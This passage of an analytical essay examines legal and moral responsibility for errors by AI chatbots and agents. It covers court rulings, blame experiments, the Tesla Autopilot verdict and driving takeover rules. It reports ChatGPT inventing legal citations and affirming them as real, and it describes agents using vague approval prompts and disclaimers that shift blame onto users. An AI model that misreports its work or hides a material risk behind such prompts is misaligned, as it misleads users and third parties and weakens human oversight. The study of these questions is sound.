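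A prominent warning might have changed the second reason, but not the first, so the judgment leaves some doubt about what would happen if Google put "this may be wrong" at the top of every overview. An accuracy warning would fit poorly with the overview's confident advice to be extremely careful in dealing with the publishers and not to pay unjustified demands. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists such recommendations among the features that made the overview look like Google's own answer.

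### Why the results differ

These decisions conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the claimants had to prove different things about different readers.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the false statement | A customer, who relied on it | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Members of the public using search |
| What the company argued | The correct rule was on a linked page | Users had received repeated warnings | Users could check the links |
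| Was fault necessary? | Yes, negligence | Yes, at least negligence | No |
| Harm | Overpaid fares | None, by his own admission | Damage to business reputation |
| Outcome | Compensation | Claim dismissed | Temporary order to stop |

Fault explains much of the difference between the two cases. The publishers in Munich sought an order to make Google stop, not damages, and German law allows such an order against whoever causes the interference, however careful they were. Google's efforts to reduce errors therefore did not matter, whereas OpenAI's efforts were close to decisive in Georgia. The publishers had also complained to Google in February, first by letter and then through its online form, and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. Walters, by contrast, never asked OpenAI for a correction.

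The courts also considered different readers, so the facts alone don't explain their rulings. The Georgia judge considered one well-informed user, a journalist who had the press release, while the Munich court considered people who glance at the top of a page of search results. Most readers of an AI answer are probably somewhere between the two. The court's choice of reader may affect liability more than the wording of a company's warning.

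None of the three decisions has much authority over other courts. *Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling, and Air Canada said it would comply. *Walters* is a trial court decision, and Tedone mentions no appeal when looking back at the case in July 2026. The Munich order is not final, since Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026). Google still maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

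*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related rulings from German courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which reached similar conclusions under competition law and personality rights. Germany may get an authoritative answer first, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. In June, however, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case over AI texts that mentioned a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz notes that each statement in those texts had a link to a search result that supported it.

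Two American cases could test disclaimers better than *Walters* did. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million. If those customers read the overview and believed it, Google can't easily argue that nobody would believe it. In the other case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim in July 2026, although the judge left the new questions about AI for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

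### Lawyers and invented citations

Responsibility does sometimes fall squarely on the user, and the clearest examples are lawyers who file court papers citing cases that don't exist.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited six invented decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He particularly criticized the lawyers for standing by the citations after the court and the other side questioned them.

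The fine did not depend on anything OpenAI had told its users. Under the federal rules of procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. That duty predates ChatGPT by decades, and it applied even though ChatGPT had told Schwartz that the cases it cited were real. The judge added that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

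English judges took the same approach in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. They told lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, and warned that those who don't could face anything from a public reprimand to a referral to the police.

LoDuca's conduct is the most relevant to agents because he did roughly what many users do with permission prompts: he approved something he hadn't examined. The court held him to his signature because the rules exist so that a named person will do the checking. Telling a lawyer "you are responsible for checking these citations" therefore describes a duty the lawyer already has. An ordinary traveller has made no such promise, and a similar statement from an agent does not give them a professional duty to audit fare rules.

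A lawyer owes this duty to the court and the client, but that doesn't mean the AI company owes nothing to anyone. Sanctions against the lawyer don't determine whether a client could also recover money from the company.

### When the human only signs off

LoDuca was responsible for work he hadn't done because he signed it. Under European data-protection law, the legal outcome sometimes depends on who actually made the decision rather than on who signed it.

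In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The argument mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the lender made the decision, a human was involved and the restriction might not apply. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score almost always led to refusal.

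The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could decline because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. LG München I reasoned similarly about AI Overviews. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so they might have no remedy if Google weren't liable for it.

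Suppose a landlord has an agent rank 80 applicants for a flat and always clicks "approve" on the first name. After *SCHUFA*, the ranking could count as the decision, and the click would not necessarily exempt it from the restrictions on automated decisions. A landlord who read the applications and sometimes chose a lower-ranked applicant would be in a much stronger position.

The ruling concerns rights such as getting an explanation or having a human reconsider, and it does not decide who pays if the ranking is wrong. The Court also didn't define "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the system's recommendations doesn't by itself show that a person relies on them strongly, since a careful person will also agree with good recommendations most of the time. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, which a later section covers.

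### When the user approved it and someone else is harmed

In most of these cases, either a user lost money or a company published something false. With an agent, a user can also approve a specific action that harms someone who wasn't part of the conversation.

Suppose a man asks an agent to free up space on a drive he shares with his sister. The agent asks "Run cleanup on /shared/old?", he clicks yes, and it permanently deletes her only copies of ten years of photographs. She can try to claim against him, the company, or both.

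Her brother can't defend himself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously, at least in California. AB 316, in force there since 1 January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, not only for AI companies. He can still argue that he took reasonable care, and the wording of the prompt would be important evidence, since the path `/shared/old` didn't indicate that the folder held her photographs.

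The company can't rely on its terms of service against the sister, who never accepted them. Its better argument would be that her brother's "yes" was the real cause of the loss. AB 316 would still allow this argument, because it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In common-law systems, a later human act is less likely to relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if the act was foreseeable, and careless approval is very foreseeable. A lawyer for the sister could cite Anthropic's own experiment with testers to argue that a company that relies on approval prompts knows many people will click through them. The company could answer that asking was still more careful than not asking. The next section covers driving cases, which raise a similar problem about a human who is supposed to be watching.

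She would have a clearer route under the new EU directive if the agent is defective. A manufacturer generally can't reduce what it owes the injured person because a third party, here the brother, contributed to the harm. National law would determine whether the company could then recover some of the money from him. But she would first have to prove that the agent was defective, and the company would probably argue that an agent that asks before deleting is as safe as people are entitled to expect. The answer might depend on whether a court thinks a question that shows only a file path is a real safeguard.

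If the agent had instead sent her employer a false message about her, the directive wouldn't cover the resulting loss of wages or reputation. She would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires proving that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, proposes the simpler rule that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. For a company's chatbot, this gives a clear answer close to what the tribunal decided in *Moffatt*. The answer is less clear for a personal agent, because both the brother and the company could be said to have deployed it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on shopping agents, will take responsibility for purchases people don't want, but does not resolve the problem.

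Under American law, a user can be liable for an agent's purchase without having approved it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. So an airline could often hold a user to a ticket that the agent bought without asking. The user's dispute would then be with the company that made the agent.

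It is still unsettled how much an approval affects liability between the user and that company. Courts have two familiar models, signatures and informed consent in medicine. A person who signs a contract is usually bound by it whether or not they read it, but a patient's agreement protects the doctor only if the doctor explained the important risks. An approval given after a full comparison of the Lisbon fares would satisfy either model. A click on "Shall I continue?" might be enough if it works like a signature, but it would fail as informed consent because the user never learned about the arrival time.

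Neither model fits the sister. Her brother may have accepted a risk for himself by clicking yes, but she didn't authorise him to accept it for her. His approval might affect how he and the company divide the cost of her loss, but it doesn't show that she agreed to bear that loss herself.

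## Can handing a decision back be a way of shifting blame?

In the last example, the brother clicked yes on "Run cleanup on /shared/old?" and destroyed his sister's photographs. He learned almost nothing from the question, but the company could point to his recorded approval afterwards. People who complain that an assistant is "covering itself" usually mean something like this.

A statement is *blame-shifting* if it protects the speaker, or the speaker's maker, when things go wrong and doesn't help the listener decide better. A surgical consent form protects the hospital, but if it explains the main risks clearly, it also helps the patient choose, so it isn't blame-shifting. A rough test is to imagine deleting the statement and ask who would be worse off.

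In the Lisbon case, the line about checking bookings shifts blame. The agent has already bought the non-refundable ticket, so the user would lose nothing if the line were deleted, but the company might lose a sentence that is useful in a dispute. "Shall I continue?" is a mixed case. It helps the user a little by giving them a chance to stop the purchase, but it protects the company far more than it informs the user. Without the message that compares the two fares, the user would be much worse off.

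How much blame shifts to the user is a poor sign of whether something is wrong, because the fare comparison probably shifts more blame than the disclaimer does.

The definition is weak because nearly any caution helps somebody. The plain reminder to verify seemed to help people with law-school test questions, which they could reread. The same reminder helps nobody after a non-refundable purchase, so whether a phrase is useful or shifts blame depends on where it is used.

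### Whose blame, and does anyone have to intend it?

An agent has no savings, job or professional licence to lose, so its disclaimers mostly deflect blame from the company, even when they are worded as remarks about the agent itself ("I can make mistakes").

An employer can also shift blame by having an agent hand decisions back to staff. Imagine an accounts department where an agent prepares 300 payments a day and a clerk approves them. If one goes to a fraudster, the firm can point to the clerk's approval, even though the clerk didn't choose the agent or set the number of payments, and may have had ten seconds for each.

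Handing a decision back can shift blame even if nobody planned it. A model may produce the sentence "the decision is ultimately yours" because its training text is full of such phrases, or because the people who rated its answers liked them. The sentence still protects the company. How harshly to judge the company depends partly on what it intended and what it knew. A company that knows how few people catch a dangerous command, and still treats their approval as its main safeguard, has less excuse than one that never checked how many do.

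### Moral crumple zones

The best-known account of this problem, Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), predates AI agents. It compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

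One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot couldn't work without them. The pilots had to take control without the computer's normal protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The other tried to take over, but the controls were designed in a way that kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

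The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish's most useful observation for AI agents is that certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard this autopilot hadn't failed, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have. A company could likewise define a correctly working agent as one that asks before it acts. Any disaster caused by an action the user approved would then be user error by definition, however uninformative the agent's question was.

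The pilots did make a serious mistake, though, and had enough altitude to recover from it. Elish doesn't deny this. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public blamed the software rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly.

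The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 fits that pattern. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

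### When a rule requires the human

Governments can create moral crumple zones by law. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies cause harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When a tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

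In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition search, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. In another, Austria's employment service defended an algorithm that scored job seekers' prospects, stressing that its counsellors had the final say.

The Detroit chief had a point, since a competent investigator would have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. But the department chose to give its investigators a tool that produces plausible but wrong matches. Before agencies rely on an algorithm with human oversight, Green wants them to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the oversight works.

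Weak oversight can be better than none. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, still prevents that one. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to what agencies claim on the strength of that oversight. An agency would have much more trouble getting its algorithm approved if it said its counsellors would catch about one error in seven.

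### Experiments on who gets the blame

Elish worked from famous accidents, which leaves open whether people generally blame the human more. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested this with invented crashes. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver that monitored the first and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales.

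In the first study, people blamed the machine less when a human was monitoring it and also made a mistake. They gave the machine 57.2 points of blame when it was the main driver with a human monitor, compared with 68 for exactly the same behaviour when both drivers were machines.

The human also got more blame than the machine in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra points for the human |
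|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short descriptions of a crash | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Dilemmas: kill one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to what the public thinks because it used a nationally representative sample of American adults, and it found a gap of only 2.6 points out of 100. The direction of the gap is well supported, but a difference this small is a weak basis for predicting how a jury would behave. Awad and colleagues still predicted that juries would go too easy on carmakers when both the driver and the car had erred.

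When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, human or machine. So a human in the loop doesn't automatically take the blame. The human has to have missed something too, as happens when an agent asks for approval of a bad action and the human grants it.

Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. It would be fairer if people made allowances for how hard the human's job was.

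Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients came to harm. Participants judged doctors who had accepted an AI's advice to give standard treatment more favorably than those who had rejected it. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described a patient suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed. Among participants, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. A reviewer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, even when their own judgment is better.

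When Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI's alerts were false, support for the patient fell from 73% to 49%, even though the AI had been right in this case. In a second story, about a missed lung cancer, the same kind of information made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing how a disclaimer affects blame. The specific information about errors protected the human who had to judge the AI's output, which may surprise people who think of disclaimers as protecting the maker.

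No experiment appears to have tested how a stock disclaimer or an approval step in an AI agent affects whom people blame. Claims that the public accepts "the user approved it" as an excuse, including those above about the clerk and the brother, rest on analogy with cars and X-rays.

### What a jury did: Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury heard a case similar to Awad and colleagues' scenario. In April 2019 George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

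Tesla had told drivers to pay attention at all times. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that the instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, which is where McGee was using it. He was also pressing the accelerator in a 45 mph zone. Before the trial, Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025).

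The car had repeatedly detected McGee's inattention. When he ignored its warnings, it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until he put the car in park and back into drive. He had received 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the drive that ended in the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads and done more to make sure drivers were watching. They could also point to a 2016 promotional video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which nearly matches the definition of a moral crumple zone.

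In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The jury put most of the blame on the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but it also held the carmaker partly responsible. It may have mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. With the same 67–33 split, an injured driver would have collected nothing in most states. A company that relies on a human supervisor therefore faces more legal risk from bystanders like Benavides, or the sister with the photographs, than from the supervisor.

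Tesla's warnings did more than shift blame. A driver who obeyed them would not have crashed, and the alerts came while there was still time to act. McGee also had far more control than the Air France pilots, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. A better criticism is that Tesla kept relying on warnings after he had repeatedly ignored them. Similarly, if an agent records a user approving 40 prompts within a second each, its maker would struggle to defend the 41st as a safeguard.

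In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages.

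The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), joined by three other trade groups, argues in Tesla's defense that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that holding Tesla liable for not adding more safety features would discourage companies from adding any. It also cites a 2025 Florida appeals court decision rejecting punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. These are serious arguments, and the award could well shrink. The brief is less persuasive in claiming both that Tesla's warnings were sufficient and that requiring more would lead consumers to ignore warnings altogether. If people stop reading warnings that easily, a company can't rely much on the ones it has already given.

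### Disclosure can make the adviser worse

A disclaimer may affect the speaker as well as the listener and anyone assigning blame. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. One group of participants saw the jars briefly from a distance and had to estimate what the coins were worth. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, gave them a figure to help.

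When the researchers paid advisers for the accuracy of the estimates, the advice averaged about $16.50. When they paid advisers for high estimates, the advice averaged about $20 if the payment was kept secret and about $24 if advisers had to disclose it. Estimators who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not by enough, and were less accurate than those who hadn't been told.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the listener to discount what they said. They may also have felt that giving fair warning gave them a *moral licence* to look after themselves.

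Later studies make the finding look less general. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased in settings with a strong norm of putting the client first, such as medicine. But *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure and yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

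None of these experiments involved AI, and a conflict of interest is different from a chance of error. People may also not feel awkward about distrusting an app. The parallel is most likely to hold for the people who design agents. A team that has put "check your booking" at the bottom of the page may feel less need to build an agent that notices a 40-minute margin. This is a guess, but the work on disclosure suggests a remedy, which is to require warnings that companies would rather not give. Advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. A company that had to publish how often its booking agent gets fare rules wrong might fix the agent first.

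### Users can shift blame too

People can also use an agent to avoid responsibility for things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

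About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. In one version, they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and just 12% to 16% chose full honesty. Setting a goal let them seek profit without telling the machine to lie.

This fits the idea that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, though the experiments measured dishonesty, not guilt. Delegating to a machine may also have a practical advantage, since Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people who caused harm through a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who caused it through another person.

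A specific question removes some of that cover. Suppose someone tells an agent to sell their car for as much as possible, and their messages mention a noise from the gearbox. If the agent leaves the noise out of the advert without asking, the owner benefits without having chosen to hide it. If it asks "Your messages mention a gearbox noise. Shall I include it in the advert?", the owner has to decide. Where the law requires disclosure, the agent should refuse to hide the fault, whatever the owner answers. But many flaws are minor enough that an honest seller might or might not mention them, and for those the question rightly puts the responsibility on the owner. A general reminder such as "You are responsible for the accuracy of your listing" would not do this, because the owner could accept it without thinking about the gearbox.

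Köbis and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tried to stop language models from carrying out dishonest requests. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task at hand worked best, while general reminders about ethics were less effective.

### Some choices do belong to the user

Companies should still tell people when a decision is theirs, as it often is. Whether to risk missing the opening, leave a job or forgive a friend depends on what a person cares about, and an assistant that settled such questions to spare the user any blame would be treating an adult like a child. When two treatments are reasonable, a good doctor tells the patient that the choice is theirs, and nobody accuses the doctor of dodging responsibility.

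People seem to want agents to ask before acting. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for everyday tasks. After the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the students rated their wish for it to ask first at 4.65 out of 5. Some regretted letting it act even when they rated the result a success, because it had done something they hadn't authorised. The sample is small and unusual, but this complaint isn't about errors, so a more accurate agent wouldn't remove it.

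Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a similar reluctance among 121 people who considered using AI advisers tailored to their own values. Participants were more willing to consult an adviser than to let one act for them. They rejected all the advisers 12% of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38% of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and most choices still went to one of the advisers.

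Letting users take some responsibility also helps keep options open to them. If companies had to take the blame for every choice their users made, they would have good reason to take the choices away. The booking agent would stop offering flights that land 40 minutes before anything important, even to people who would happily take the risk to save €150.

This argument works only for choices the user really had, so it can't justify blaming them for an arrival time they never saw. An agent could also abuse genuine questions by asking so many that, whatever happened, the user would have approved something that covered it, much as a nervous doctor orders tests to have them on file. Each question might pass the deletion test on its own, even though together they left the user less able to decide anything.

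## What does a person need in order to take a decision back?

An agent can ask a question, wait for the answer and still leave the user unable to make the decision. Doctors have the same problem with patients, and much of the law on informed consent is about when a patient's "yes" counts as valid consent.

The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, and later said that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen.

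The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court added that doctors don't meet this duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature.

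The 40-minute margin in Lisbon easily meets the test for a material risk. Most people flying to a conference would want to know about it, and an agent that can read the user's calendar may see that this user is meeting a client at the opening.

### Five conditions

A patient's consent is valid if the patient has the relevant information, can understand and weigh it, and chooses freely. Adapted to agents, this gives five conditions for a valid handback, and the Lisbon booking could fail any of them:

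- The user knows what they are deciding and what follows from it. "Shall I continue?" leaves out the arrival time. A 30-line itinerary includes it, but the user may not find it.
- They are competent to judge the question. Someone who has never been to Lisbon can't say whether 40 minutes is enough to get through passport control and across the city.
- They have time to decide. The agent might ask during a meeting, about a fare that expires in five minutes.
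- They have a real alternative. If the agent asks only after the €560 fare has sold out, the comparison comes too late.
- They have the authority to choose. The person typing may be booking for a colleague, who is the one who would miss the opening.

When a user doesn't know enough to make a decision, an agent can often look up the missing facts itself, such as how long passport queues usually are, and ask only how much the user would mind missing the first half hour.

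A real alternative can be unattractive. If the €410 fare were the only one under €600, the user could still spend more or stay at home. But the question is a formality unless answering "no" changes what the agent does.

Authority to decide is less of a problem in medicine, because an adult patient is usually deciding about their own body. Agents work with shared drives, company cards and team calendars, so the person an agent asks is often deciding for other people too.

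Small decisions need less care. A doctor gets written consent before surgery but takes a patient rolling up a sleeve as agreement to a blood-pressure check. An agent that explained the refund rules for a €3 bus ticket would waste the user's time.

### How a car hands back control

Driving law has detailed rules for how a machine returns control to a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the driver must take over, the car issues a *transition demand*.

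Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's built-in screen when the car detects roadworks that it can't handle:

- The car immediately turns off the film and shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, along with a sound, a vibration or both.
- Within 4 seconds the warning gets stronger, and it must now include something the driver can feel.
- The car keeps driving while it waits.
- If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first warning. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes to a standstill and stays there until someone drives it away.

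After a severe failure, the car may start this manoeuvre at once. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

The car must also check whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and look for at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that they are available, such as blinking or head movements. During a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel gets control only once the car detects that they are paying attention, for example that they are looking at the road.

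The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets similar requirements but doesn't fix the number of seconds. The transition period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who might legally be in the seat, including people with disabilities. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, signal when the time is up, and respond safely if nobody takes over. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asks whether Britain should set a minimum, and describes the UN's 10 seconds as the de facto international benchmark.

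The Act also sets when responsibility passes, at least for criminal offences. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is called the *user-in-charge*. Unlike the Tesla driver in the Florida case, who was supposed to supervise Autopilot throughout, a user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, they commit no offence as a result of how the car drives.

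That immunity ends when the transition period does, even if the user-in-charge has not taken over. But they keep the immunity if the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response. Someone who does take over also has a defence if the car had already made an offence unavoidable, provided they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would.

The Act is not fully in force yet. The law firm CMS expects it to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

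### How long people take

Most drivers need less than ten seconds to make their first move when taking back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* (2022), drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.30.

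A person who has responded to a handover may also not be in control yet. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The second stage took as long as 21.20 seconds. Judging by button presses alone would have made these drivers look ready several seconds too early, and judging by clicks on "approve" could be misleading in the same way.

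Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request used sound or vibration, and when they had been through a takeover before. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that occupied their eyes. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very short deadlines take over quickly but poorly, because they overreact.

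Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse again when drivers are given more time than they need to take over. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need in the situation at hand and add a margin.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that hands a decision back has to describe the situation as well as alert the person, because someone who looks up from a meeting to answer it sees only what it has written. A car's warning can contain almost no information, since a driver who looks up can see the roadworks.

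Drivers have also passed a test, and the car can check where they are looking. People can approve an agent's shell commands without passing any test, and few would want a camera checking that they had read its messages. A car's requests for the driver to take over should also be fairly rare, whereas a coding agent can send enough prompts to cause approval fatigue.

When a driver doesn't respond, stopping the car is usually acceptable. Waiting is sometimes easier for a software agent, since a question about deleting photographs can go unanswered for a month without hurting anyone. But fares can rise while an agent waits, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave them in a worse state than before. In these cases, as in the UN rule for motorway exits, the agent should ask early enough that it can still stop safely if no answer comes.

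The British rule on responsibility doesn't suit AI agents well. It is fair to hold a user-in-charge responsible after an unanswered demand to take over, because they have to stay awake, in the driver's seat and ready to drive. An agent's user has usually gone off to do something else, which is why they delegated the task. If they miss a message about the €410 fare, the agent shouldn't treat their silence as permission to buy it.

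### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act has a more general list of what a human overseer needs. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
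- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An ordinary booking agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

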